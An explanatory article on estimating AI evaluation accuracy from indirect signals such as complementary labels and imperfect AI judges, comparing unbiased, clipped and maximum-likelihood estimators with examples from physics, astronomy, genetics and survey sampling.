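# Unbiased or plausible: how to estimate AI performance from indirect signals

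## Estimating accuracy when nobody grades the answers

An evaluation of an AI system usually produces a rate, such as the share of questions the system answers correctly or the share of its outputs that cause harm. The simplest way to estimate that rate is to have people who know the right answers mark a sample. This is harder when the questions are difficult or the outputs are numerous. A medical case may span several specialities, so that no single doctor can mark the answer, and a system with millions of users produces far more text than people can read. Evaluators then use indirect signals, which are observations that depend on whether an answer is right or harmful but don't prove it either way. A cardiologist who can't name the disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. A second language model can mark the outputs, though it makes mistakes. A system that fails at a dangerous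 task may still have completed half the steps.

If evaluators know how the signal relates to accuracy, they can estimate accuracy from it with a short calculation. The estimate is right on average, but in any one evaluation it can be far off, and sometimes it is impossible, such as an accuracy of minus 50%. Evaluators can report an impossible estimate anyway, because the method is right on average. They can also move it to the nearest possible value, or blend it with what they expected beforehand. Instead of a single number, they can report a limit that the true accuracy probably doesn't cross. The choice matters most when the estimate determines whether a company may release a system.

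### Bias, variance and bounds

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as "count the correct answers and divide by the number of questions." The data are a random sample, so applying the same rule to a fresh sample gives a different number, and statisticians judge the rule by its results over many imagined samples. The bias of an estimator is the average of those results minus the true value, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. The variance of an estimator is the average squared distance between the results and their average. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it has the same units as the estimate.

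Neither bias nor variance is enough on its own to judge a rule. A rule can be right on average but vary so much that no single result is useful, or it can return nearly the same wrong answer every time. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, covers both faults because it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Accepting a little bias can therefore reduce the total error if it removes a lot of variance.

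A confidence bound is a limit from a procedure that misses the true value at most a stated share of the time, say 5%. The 5% applies to the procedure over many repetitions, not to the particular limit an evaluator has computed. A credible bound is a limit that holds with a stated probability given the data and a prior, which describes what the evaluator thought likely before seeing the data. Someone who accepts the prior can then make the kind of claim most people want to make, such as "there is a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 2%", but someone who rejects it cannot.

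Evaluators also have to choose which kind of accuracy to estimate. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be sampled. The formulas below treat questions as random draws from a population, so they estimate generalized accuracy.

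### What a ruled-out option reveals

For a multiple-choice question with K options, one of them correct, an ordinary label identifies the correct option, while a complementary label identifies one of the wrong ones. Takashi Ishida and colleagues introduced complementary labels to machine learning in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) as an inexpensive way to train image classifiers and similar systems. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies them to tasks too broad for any one expert. A specialist who can't solve the whole problem can often rule out an option that falls within their own field.

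In their procedure, the evaluator picks one of a question's K options uniformly at random, finds the expert responsible for that option, and asks whether it is the answer. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, which happens for one question in K on average. A "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out that option. Because the draw is uniform, each of the K−1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The method depends on this, and would fail if the experts volunteered whichever option looked most clearly wrong to them.

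Now let the AI system answer a question that carries a complementary label, and write A for its true accuracy. If the system is right, it cannot have picked the excluded option, since that option is wrong. If the system is wrong, it has picked one of the K−1 wrong options, and the label excludes that same option with probability 1/(K−1). So the system lands on the excluded option with probability (1−A)/(K−1), and the probability that it avoids the excluded option is

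1 − (1−A)/(K−1) = (A+K−2)/(K−1).

The evaluator can observe the share of labels on which the system avoids the excluded option. Call that share q. Setting q equal to the expression above and solving for A gives the estimator:

estimated accuracy = (K−1)q − (K−2).

The corrected estimate is unbiased because it is a straight-line function of q, so averaging it gives the same result as applying the function to the average of q. The correction is needed because, with four options, a system that gets every question wrong still avoids the excluded option two times in three, so q alone would greatly overstate its accuracy.

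This formula is a special case of an older one. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) showed how to rewrite any measure of a classifier's error so that it can be estimated from complementary labels alone. If the measure is "right or wrong", the rewritten version counts K−1 errors each time the system picks the excluded option and none otherwise. This count can be wrong on a single question, but it averages out over many, because a wrong answer is the excluded option only once in K−1 times.

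The variance follows from the same setup. Each label yields a yes or a no, so the share q has variance q(1−q)/n over n labels, with q here standing for its expected value. The estimator multiplies q by K−1, which multiplies the variance by (K−1)². After substitution this comes to

variance = (A+K−2)(1−A)/n.

With ordinary labels, the variance is A(1−A)/n. Yin and colleagues divide the variance for complementary labels by this and find that an evaluator needs 1+(K−2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. This number rises with the number of options and falls as the system gets better. Checking a strong system on four-option questions takes only a few complementary labels for each ordinary one, but checking a weak system on sixteen-option questions takes a great many.

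### Sixteen options and thirty labels

The expensive case is the instructive one. Suppose there are 16 options, the evaluator has 30 complementary labels, and the system's true accuracy is 0.20. The estimator is then 15q − 14. If the system never picks an excluded option, q is 1 and the estimate is 1, a perfect score. Each time it does pick one, q drops by 1/30 and the estimate drops by 15/30, or 0.5. There is nothing in between. The chance of such a pick is 0.8/15 per label, about 5.3%, and the binomial distribution gives the rest:

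| Excluded options picked, out of 30 | Estimated accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 27% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 14% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 5% |
| 5 or more | −1.5 or lower | 2% |

The system picks an excluded option 1.6 times on average, so the average estimate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.20, which equals the true accuracy. But no single estimate can be 0.20. About 21% of estimates are negative, and the standard deviation is 0.62, even though accuracy can only range from 0 to 1. Thirty ordinary labels would have given a standard deviation of 0.07. To match that with complementary labels, the evaluator would need 71 times as many, or 2,130.

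An estimate of 1.0 misses the truth by 0.8, while an estimate of −0.5 misses it by 0.7. The estimate of 1.0 also turns up more often and is harder to recognize as an error, because accuracy can't be negative but it can be 1.0. Somebody who threw away the negative results and trusted the rest would keep all of the overestimates. The estimator also has a large mean squared error. With no bias, it equals the variance, 0.38, whereas an evaluator who ignored the data and always wrote down 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 0.09. That guess provides no evidence about the system, so the comparison shows the limits of mean squared error as well as the weakness of the estimator.

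Estimates can also take impossible values during training. Ishida and colleagues trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits from complementary labels alone by minimising an estimate of the loss, a measure of error whose true value cannot be negative. After about 100 passes through the data, the estimate fell below zero. The model's accuracy on new digits peaked at around the same point and then declined. With a more flexible network, the estimate went negative sooner and accuracy fell further.

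### Tests against known answers

Yin and colleagues checked the estimator on public benchmarks with known answers. They hid the answers, generated complementary labels by drawing a wrong option at random, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full set. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on all but the mathematics questions, for which they used GPT-4.1-nano. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over three runs, with the average within-run standard deviation in brackets.

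| Benchmark | Options | Labels of each kind | Accuracy on full set | Estimate from ordinary labels | Estimate from complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 300 | 77.97 | 78.33 (2.38) | 77.00 (7.95) |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 300 | 92.66 | 92.89 (1.48) | 92.67 (2.67) |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 4 | 120 | 59.52 | 64.17 (4.39) | 59.17 (9.42) |
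| MATH (multiple-choice version) | 5 | 300 | 44.21 | 47.56 (2.88) | 48.44 (7.72) |

The complementary estimates are close to the full-set accuracy, and on GPQA the complementary estimate is even closer than the ordinary one. The standard deviations show that this is luck. On MMLU-Pro, the estimates had a standard deviation of 12.49 points across the three complementary runs, so their average of 77.00 is partly the result of errors that happened to cancel. The bracketed figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they are calculated by putting each run's own estimate into the variance formula. They are predictions of the scatter, which only the spread between runs can test, and three runs are very few.

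The test closest to the sixteen-option example uses Japanese company reports. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of financial tasks based on annual filings. One task is to identify a company's industry from its accounts, out of 16 options. Language models scored between 9% and 41% in that paper's experiments, compared with about 6% for blind guessing. Yin and colleagues treated each industry as a sector analyst who knows only that sector. They estimated the model's accuracy at 19.35% using ordinary labels and 10.75% using complementary labels, with within-run standard deviations of 7.13 and 16.46 points, respectively.

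The benchmark behind those figures has 496 test reports. (The industry counts that Sugiura and colleagues list add up to 496, although their table prints a total of 476.) Asking one random analyst about each report should produce a "yes" for one in sixteen, which makes 31 ordinary labels and 465 complementary ones. The published numbers match this split. With 31 ordinary labels, runs of 7, 7 and 4 correct answers give an average accuracy of 19.35%. With 465 complementary labels, runs in which the model picked the excluded industry 25, 28 and 30 times give an average estimated accuracy of 10.75%. Both standard deviations also match the printed values. An appendix to the paper describes a different scheme, in which each report yields all fifteen of its exclusions at once. Under that scheme, a wrong answer would match exactly one of the fifteen exclusions, so the corrected estimate would equal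 the ordinary accuracy on those reports. The split of 496 into 31 and 465, and the wide standard deviation, fit one exclusion per report.

The complementary estimate was therefore more than twice as noisy as the ordinary one, despite using fifteen times as many labels. If the reconstruction is right, the three runs gave 19.4%, 9.7% and 3.2%, and two more unlucky picks would have made the last one negative. Even with 465 labels, the estimate for a model with a true accuracy of 20% would be negative about 9% of the time. Extending the set to 3,269 reports reduced the standard deviation of the complementary estimate to 5.86 points, compared with 2.89 for the ordinary one.

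An evaluator who has both ordinary and complementary labels can combine the accuracy estimates from each, weighting them by the inverse of their variance. At 20% accuracy and 16 options, with fifteen complementary labels for every ordinary one, the best weights put about 83% on the estimate from ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues used this method on the original EDINET-Bench set and estimated accuracy at 17.95%, with a standard deviation of 6.53 points, slightly lower than the 7.13 points from the 31 ordinary labels alone.

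A computer generated all these labels from the correct answers, drawing the exclusions uniformly at random. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't test whether real analysts would answer reliably.

### When an AI judge marks the answers

The other common indirect signal is a verdict from an AI judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, 1978) pointed out that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction. The same correction applies to an AI judge's mistakes, because the judge is a screening test for correct (or harmful) answers.

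Two numbers describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it marks as correct; its specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it marks as wrong. Write A again for the true accuracy and p for the share of outputs that the judge marks as correct. These marks come from two places: correct answers that the judge recognises, and wrong answers that slip past it. On average, then,

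p = sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A).

Collecting the terms in A gives p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × A + (1 − specificity). The bracket is Youden's index, J for short. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks have nothing to do with the truth. Solving for A gives the correction:

estimated accuracy = (p + specificity − 1)/J.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to AI judges. Their example is a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score is too high for any system with an accuracy below 75% and too low for any system above that, so it understates the difference between weak and very strong systems.

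For this judge, J is 0.6. Suppose it marks 25% of a system's outputs as correct. The corrected accuracy is then (0.25 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or −0.083. The estimate is negative because a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers should pass about 30% of the outputs even if every one is wrong, and this one passed fewer. This can happen by chance. If a system gives 100 outputs and all are wrong, the judge will pass 25 or fewer about 16% of the time. A negative estimate can also result from wrong figures for the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

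Evaluators rarely know those two figures exactly, so they estimate them from a calibration set, which contains examples with trusted labels that show how often the judge errs. The corrected estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased, because it divides by an uncertain quantity. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the corrected estimate is still less biased than the raw score once the calibration set is large enough. A judge near chance level needs a much larger set than a good one.

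The calibration set also adds noise, sometimes most of it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test with an estimated sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 3.7 points, so the estimate is less than one standard error above zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The test was very good by the standards of AI judges, but the error was large relative to the estimate because HIV was rare among the participants.

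### Why inverting a weak signal multiplies its noise

The complementary-label correction and the judge correction are the same formula. "The system avoided the excluded option" is a test for correctness. Every correct answer passes, so the test's sensitivity is 1. A wrong answer fails only if it is the excluded option, which happens with probability 1/(K−1), so the specificity is 1/(K−1). J is then also 1/(K−1), and the judge correction becomes (K−1)q − (K−2). On a sixteen-option question, a complementary label is equivalent to a judge with a J of 0.067, and most evaluators would reject such a judge.

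A signal with a small J changes little when accuracy changes. For the judge above, the expected share of positive marks runs from 0.30, when every answer is wrong, to 0.90, when every answer is right. For the sixteen-option labels, the share of avoided exclusions runs only from 0.933 to 1. The correction rescales each range to run from 0 to 1, which also magnifies the sampling noise. Standard deviations are multiplied by 1/J and variances by 1/J², as Edwards and colleagues set out for the case of known sensitivity and specificity. The standard deviation therefore grows by a factor of 1.67 for the judge and 15 for the labels.

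The same stretching produces impossible estimates. Whenever the observed share falls outside the band, the corrected value falls outside the range from 0 to 1. In the sixteen-option example, the expected share is 0.947, only 0.013 above the floor of the band, while the share from 30 labels has a standard deviation of 0.041, so it often falls below the floor. The standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a fifteenfold stretch would by itself require 225 times as many labels. The actual factor is 71 because the system nearly always avoids the excluded option, which leaves less noise to stretch.

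## The case for keeping an unbiased estimate, even an impossible one

Physicists, astronomers and geneticists often publish impossible estimates unchanged, although an evaluator who calculates an accuracy of −50% would naturally want to change it. One reason is that removing the impossible values would bias the estimator. As *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) points out, if the true value is zero, an unbiased estimate that is never negative must always be exactly zero, because no negative results could balance a positive one.

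No unbiased estimator for complementary labels can avoid negative values entirely. With 30 labels, a system that gets every question wrong can pick the excluded option any number of times from 0 to 30. To average zero for that system without ever going negative, an estimator would have to return zero for each of those counts. It would then also return zero for a system that is right 20% of the time, so it would be biased. *On nonnegative unbiased estimators* (2013) proves more generally that, without further knowledge of how the estimates are distributed, no procedure can turn unbiased estimates of a positive quantity into an unbiased estimate that is never negative.

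### Pooling the sixteen-option example

Suppose many teams repeat the sixteen-option evaluation of the same system, each with its own 30 complementary labels, and the true accuracy is again 0.20. As the number of teams grows, the average of their estimates approaches 0.20, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

If each team replaces a negative estimate with zero before reporting it, a team reports 1 with probability 0.193, 0.5 with probability 0.326 and 0 otherwise, so the average approaches 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.326, or about 0.36. If the teams discarded their negative estimates instead, the average would approach 0.45. Adding more teams wouldn't remove the bias in either case.

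Clipping lowers the variance of one team's estimate from 0.379 to 0.148, and a single clipped estimate has less than half the mean squared error of a single unbiased one. But averaging over m teams divides only the variance by m. The bias of 0.156 stays, and its square adds 0.0245 to the error. The mean squared error of the average is therefore 0.379/m without clipping and 0.148/m + 0.0245 with it. The two are equal when m is about 9.4, so the unbiased average has the smaller error with ten or more teams.

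| Teams pooled | Mean squared error, unbiased | Mean squared error, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

The threshold of ten teams is specific to this example. If the system got every question wrong, averaging the unbiased estimates would be more accurate than averaging the clipped ones with five or more teams. At a true accuracy of 0.5, it would take 37 teams, because clipping then adds much less bias.

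The teams also have to be weighted, and weighting them by their number of labels is safer than weighting by the inverse of the variance, as meta-analysts usually do. Meta-analysts often calculate a study's variance from its own estimate. Here, the variance formula gives zero at an estimated accuracy of 1, so any team that happened to see no excluded picks would get infinite weight under inverse-variance weighting.

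Publishing the counts meets most of the demands of those who defend the unbiased estimate, even if the team then clips it, because their argument is about what gets recorded. A reader can average ten raw estimates and then clip the average, but can't recover the raw estimates from clipped ones, since a zero may stand for two excluded picks or for six. Ishida and colleagues similarly stopped the estimated loss from going negative while training classifiers on complementary labels, but noted that the unbiased version could still be used on held-out data to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

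### Fields that publish impossible values

The KATRIN experiment in Germany tries to measure the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, from the energies of electrons emitted by decaying tritium. The shape of the energy spectrum depends on the square of the neutrino's mass, and the fitted value of that square can be negative even though the true value can't. *Analysis methods for the first KATRIN neutrino-mass measurement* (2021) reports a first result of −1.0 eV² (squared electronvolts), with an uncertainty of about 1. If the true mass were zero, a result at least that negative would occur 16% of the time.

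The second measurement, in *First direct neutrino-mass measurement with sub-eV sensitivity* (2021), gave +0.26 with an uncertainty of 0.34, and the physicists combined it with the first. A simple average of the two, weighted by precision, is about 0.13. If they had recorded the first result as zero, it would have been about 0.23. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2024), which fits five rounds of measurement together, again reports a negative value, −0.14. The model deliberately allows negative values that arise from statistical fluctuations. The physicists give a separate upper limit of 0.45 eV on the mass itself.

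Astronomers also keep impossible estimates, on a much larger scale. The Gaia satellite measures parallaxes, the small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Nearer stars have larger parallaxes, and a true parallax can't be negative. According to *Benfords law in the Gaia universe* (2020), 26% of the parallaxes in Gaia's second data release are negative. *Gaia Data Release 2. Summary of the contents and survey properties* (2018) explains why, using the catalogue's half-million quasars. They are so distant that their true parallax is practically zero, so about half of their measured values should be negative. The summary calls negative parallaxes "perfectly valid measurements". In *Gaia Data Release 2: using Gaia parallaxes*, Luri and colleagues (2018) simulated the catalogue and found that removing the negative values to get a "clean" sample biased the results.

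An analyst can keep a raw estimate without believing it. *Fundamental stellar parameters and metallicities from Bayesian spectroscopy* (2013) describes a method that uses a prior to rule out negative true parallaxes, but it warns against clipping negative measurements. The more negative the measurement, the more tightly the method concentrates its estimate of the true parallax near zero, and the farther away it places the star. Clipping would discard that information before the prior is applied.

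Geneticists have the same problem when they estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation that is due to genetic differences. In *Benchmarking Heritability Estimation Strategies Across 86 Configurations* (2026), more than 15% of 844 estimates were negative. The benchmark keeps them and doesn't exclude methods for producing them. In *A meta‐analysis on the heritability of vertebrate telomere length*, which pools studies of the caps on the ends of chromosomes, removing 13 out-of-range estimates made a significant difference between statistical methods disappear and a difference between wild and artificial settings appear. A plot of the studies also hinted that small studies with low or negative estimates had gone unpublished, although a formal test didn't confirm it. If such results are missing, the errors in the published estimates no longer cancel out, no matter how carefully each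 team avoided bias.

Sometimes a negative value is meaningful. A variance component measures how much of the variation in an experiment comes from differences between groups, such as plots of land. A variance can't be negative, but the component can also be read as the covariance between two observations in the same group, which can be negative. This can happen when plants in the same plot compete for water and so differ more from each other than from plants in other plots. *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) notes that software that allows negative components in effect fits this wider model, in which only the variances of the data as a whole must be non-negative.

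### Impossible values as a warning

An impossible value can also show that something is wrong with the method. The most negative parallax in Gaia's first release was −24.82 milliarcseconds, with a stated uncertainty of 0.63. *Gaia Data Release 1* (2016) kept it in the catalogue because it shows that some parallaxes are wrong by at least 40 times their stated uncertainty. Clipping the negative values would have hidden this problem. Some neutrino experiments before KATRIN also produced negative squared masses, which *Do SN 1987A data yield the three neutrino masses?* (2025) attributes to systematic effects.

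In twin studies, the cause of an impossible estimate is less clear. Researchers estimate heritability from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins, so the estimate is negative if the fraternal twins are more alike. *Estimating the heritability of psychological measures in the Human Connectome Project dataset* found negative estimates for two measures that gave consistent results on retesting. The paper argues that such results, which most researchers blame on noise, may be evidence against the assumptions behind the calculation.

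The strength of the warning depends on how often noise alone would produce the value. In the sixteen-option example, a negative estimate turns up 21% of the time when everything works as intended, so a single estimate of −0.5 is weak evidence of a problem. An estimate of −2.5 requires seven excluded picks in 30, which would happen only about 0.3% of the time even if the system got every question wrong. More likely, the experts didn't exclude options at random, and perhaps concentrated on tempting wrong answers that the system also picked. If both estimates were clipped to zero, readers couldn't tell them apart.

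A believable estimate doesn't show that the assumptions hold, though, because a broken assumption can make a low accuracy look middling.

### No prior to agree on

The developer of an AI system and its regulator may have very different expectations of it, but to use the unbiased estimator they only have to agree on how the labels were produced.

Survey statisticians argued over a similar question for decades. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) recounts how Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages on seven important variables. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman showed that the sample differed substantially from the country on other important variables. He argued for random sampling because the known selection probabilities justify the estimate without a model of the population.

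The standard unbiased estimator for such samples is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its probability of being included. A district with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar districts that weren't selected. Brewer compares this estimator with predictions from a model. If the model holds exactly, its predictions do better, especially when the sample is small. Otherwise, Horvitz–Thompson is always more efficient beyond some sample size. The ten-team break-even follows the same pattern, since a slightly biased estimate does better only when data are limited.

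Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, compared a Bayesian estimator with Horvitz–Thompson on simulated data in which some outcomes go unobserved, with known probabilities. In one setup with 100 cases, the Bayesian estimator had about an eighth of the mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson. The Bayesian estimator is close to a plain average of the observed outcomes, so using it implicitly assumes that the missing outcomes are similar. In another simulation, cases with higher success rates were also more likely to be observed, and the Bayesian estimator was biased upwards. By Datta and Polson's formula for large samples, it would settle at about 0.55 when the true value was 0.50, and more data would not remove that bias.

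The complementary-label estimator uses no prior, but it still assumes uniform draws and reliable experts. These assumptions concern a procedure that both parties can inspect, whereas an opinion about the system's likely accuracy is harder to audit.

### Two absurd unbiased estimators

Some problems have an unbiased estimator that no sensible person would use. Hardy discusses a well-known example in *An Illuminating Counterexample*. Suppose harmful outputs from a system follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an unknown average of λ per day. Somebody counts X harmful outputs on one day and wants to estimate the probability of none over the next two days, which is exp(−2λ).

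Let d(x) be the estimate after a count of x. For d to be unbiased, the sum of d(x)·λˣ·exp(−λ)/x! over all counts must equal exp(−2λ) for every λ. Multiplying both sides by exp(λ) shows that the sum of d(x)·λˣ/x! must equal exp(−λ). The power series for exp(−λ) is the sum of (−1)ˣ·λˣ/x!, so d(x) must be (−1)ˣ. The only unbiased estimate is therefore +1 after an even count and −1 after an odd one. This puts the estimated probability of two clean days at 100% after a day with 200 harmful outputs and at −100% after a day with three.

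Hardy prefers the biased estimate exp(−2X), which gives 0.0025 after three harmful outputs. If λ is 1, its mean squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.98 for the unbiased estimate. *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators* (2015) repeats an even worse example from the statistician Erich Lehmann. The only unbiased estimate of the chance of three clean days, rather than two, is (−2)ˣ, which gives 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on as the number of harmful outputs rises from zero.

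The absurdity comes from using one day of data to estimate something about a longer period. With n days of data and S harmful outputs in total, (1−2/n)^S is an unbiased estimator of the probability of two clean days. For one day, this is the estimator above. For two days, it is 1 if there were no harmful outputs and 0 otherwise, which is crude but reasonable. For ten days, it is 0.8^S, which is always between 0 and 1. So the example is a good argument against unbiasedness only when data are extremely scarce.

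The other famous case is *The Circus Example*, a passage from the statistician Debabrata Basu's 1971 essay on the foundations of survey sampling. Basu imagines a circus owner who needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Sambo was of average weight three years ago, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, and they agree to pick Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4900. They draw Sambo, and the statistician uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which puts the weight of the whole herd at 100/99 of Sambo's weight. The statistician loses his job over this method, which would have given an estimate of 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant.

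If every elephant weighed 4,000 kg, the herd would weigh 200,000 kg. The estimate would be 4,040 kg in 99% of draws and 19.6 million kg in the other 1%. Across all draws it would average exactly 200,000 kg, but Alan Welsh (2011) stresses in *Basu on Survey Sampling* that the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample.

*Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011) reprints the essay with other statisticians' replies. J. C. Koop blamed the selection probabilities. If the statistician had made them proportional to the elephants' old weights, the estimate would have been the old total multiplied by the ratio of the chosen elephant's new weight to its old one. It would still have been unbiased, and if all the elephants had grown by the same proportion, it would have been exactly right whichever one the statistician drew. Basu replied that someone who trusts the growth rates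 that much doesn't need a random draw, and asked what Koop would do if Jumbo had been on hunger strike for ten days.

Jaroslav Hájek gave up exact unbiasedness instead. He divided the weighted total of the elephants' new weights by the weighted total of their old ones, so the selection probabilities cancel out when the sample is a single elephant. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the version of his estimator now common in surveys is slightly biased but often has a smaller mean squared error than Horvitz–Thompson, and that the bias shrinks as the expected sample grows. Hájek thought unbiasedness was useful only because "greatly biased estimates are poor no matter what other properties they have".

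The elephant and Poisson examples show that unbiasedness is a terrible criterion on its own, but not that it is worthless alongside others, such as low variance and a sensible sampling plan. George Barnard argued in the same discussion that the classical estimators work sensibly when little is known in advance about the individual members of a population, and that an odd counterexample is no reason to abandon them. They are still used. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), for example, builds on Horvitz–Thompson to estimate averages when only some items in a dataset get labels. It also covers a refinement that starts from a prediction for every item and uses the sampled labels only to correct the predictions. When the predictions are good, the corrections are small, so the weights add little noise.

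### Limits of the guarantee

Even when an unbiased estimator behaves well, most calculations that use its estimates give biased results. Suppose someone wants the probability that the system from the sixteen-option example answers two randomly chosen questions correctly. If its true accuracy is 0.20, that probability is 0.04. Squaring an unbiased estimate of accuracy gives, on average, the true square plus the estimate's variance, which is 0.04 + 0.379, or about 0.42. Inverting a measured parallax to get a distance also introduces bias, and a negative parallax gives a negative distance. Averaging the estimates before transforming them reduces the bias. Squaring the average of 100 teams' estimates gives about 0.044 on average.

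The guarantee also doesn't apply to the particular estimate an evaluator has. In his essay, Basu complained that theorists who can't tell how good an estimate is instead answer how well the estimator performs on average. An evaluator who gets −0.5 knows that the error is at least 0.5, and it helps little that other samples would have erred in the other direction. Defenders of unbiased estimates can only concede this and publish a measure of uncertainty next to the estimate, as KATRIN does with its upper limit.

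For AI judges, the guarantee of unbiasedness is only approximate once evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates. Geneticists face the same difficulty. *Estimating heritability of survival traits using censored multiple variance component model* (2025) allows negative estimates because its estimator is unbiased when a certain auxiliary function is known. In practice, researchers have to estimate that function, so the estimator is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, although the bias was small in most simulations and shrank with larger samples.

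With AI judges, pooling may not reduce the remaining error at all if the teams share a calibration set. Suppose the shared set happens to put the specificity of the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 at 0.75. For a system with a true accuracy of 0.20, the judge marks 42% of outputs as correct on average, so the corrected estimates average (0.42 + 0.75 − 1)/0.65, or about 0.26, however many teams are pooled. Pooling cancels only errors that differ from team to team, so the argument for keeping raw estimates is much stronger when each team calibrates the judge on its own examples.

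## The case for forcing the estimate into the possible range

The errors of unbiased estimates cancel out only when someone averages many of them. An evaluator who has one estimate and will never pool it with others can instead move it into the possible range. If the estimate is −0.5 and the true value can't be negative, zero is certainly closer to the truth.

If the true accuracy is A and an estimate falls below zero by d, its error is A + d. Clipping the estimate to zero leaves an error of A, which removes exactly d from the error, whatever A is. The same argument works for estimates above 1, and clipping leaves estimates between 0 and 1 unchanged. Clipping to a range that contains the true accuracy therefore never increases the error of a single estimate, and this holds for the evaluator's actual sample, not just on average.

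In the sixteen-option example, clipping cuts the mean squared error of a single estimate from 0.38 to 0.17, even though it introduces a bias of 0.16, which makes it a poor choice for pooling. Negative estimates are only 21% of the results but account for 57% of the original mean squared error, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Most of the remaining error comes from the 19% of samples that give a perfect score, which clipping doesn't change because 1.0 is a possible accuracy.

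Clipping to a range narrower than 0 to 1 would help more, but it requires a guess about how accurate a model can be. No language model in the EDINET-Bench experiments scored above 41% on the sixteen-industry task, so an evaluator might clip to the range from 0 to 0.5. That would reduce the mean squared error to 0.07 and the bias to 0.06. But if a new model's true accuracy were 0.8, no amount of data could bring the estimate above 0.5.

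The argument also applies to several quantities estimated together, provided that any mixture of two possible answers is itself possible. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, apply it when converting an AI judge's scores into the grades a more trusted grader would give. They require that a higher score never predicts a worse grade, and show that such restrictions, if justified, can only reduce the variance.

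### Maximum likelihood often clips by itself

Constrained maximum likelihood, a standard method, keeps the estimate in the possible range without a separate clipping step. The likelihood of a candidate accuracy is the probability of the observed data if that accuracy were the true one. Maximum likelihood gives the candidate with the highest likelihood, and the constrained version is limited to candidates in the possible range.

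Suppose the system picks the excluded option 3 times in 30. The data fit best if its chance of avoiding that option is 0.9, but even a system that gets every question wrong avoids it with probability 14/15, or about 0.933. The likelihood falls steadily as the chance of avoidance rises above 0.9, so the best-fitting possible value is 14/15, which corresponds to an accuracy of zero.

The algebra gives the same result. Yin and colleagues derive a formula for the maximum likelihood estimate from both kinds of label. Let N be the total number of labels, s the number of correct answers on ordinary labels, a the number of avoided exclusions, and t the number of wrong answers on ordinary labels plus the number of excluded picks. The formula is

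estimated accuracy = [−b + √(b² + 4N(K−2)s)]/(2N), where b = (K−2)t + (K−3)s − a.

With no ordinary labels, s is zero and the square root is the absolute value of b. If b is negative, the formula gives −b/N, which is the unbiased estimate. If b is positive, the two terms cancel and the formula gives zero. The result is therefore always the larger of zero and the unbiased estimate. Yin and colleagues write that the formula "reduces to" the unbiased estimator in this case, but that is true only when the unbiased estimate isn't negative. For the 3 excluded picks above, b is 14 × 3 − 27, or 15, so the formula gives 0 while the unbiased estimate is −0.5.

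One correct answer on an ordinary label is enough to raise the estimate above zero, since a system with zero accuracy could never have given it. Asking one random expert about each of 32 sixteen-option questions should produce about 2 ordinary labels and 30 complementary ones. If the system gets one of the two ordinary labels right and again picks 3 excluded options, the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.28.

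### Importance sampling and the one huge weight

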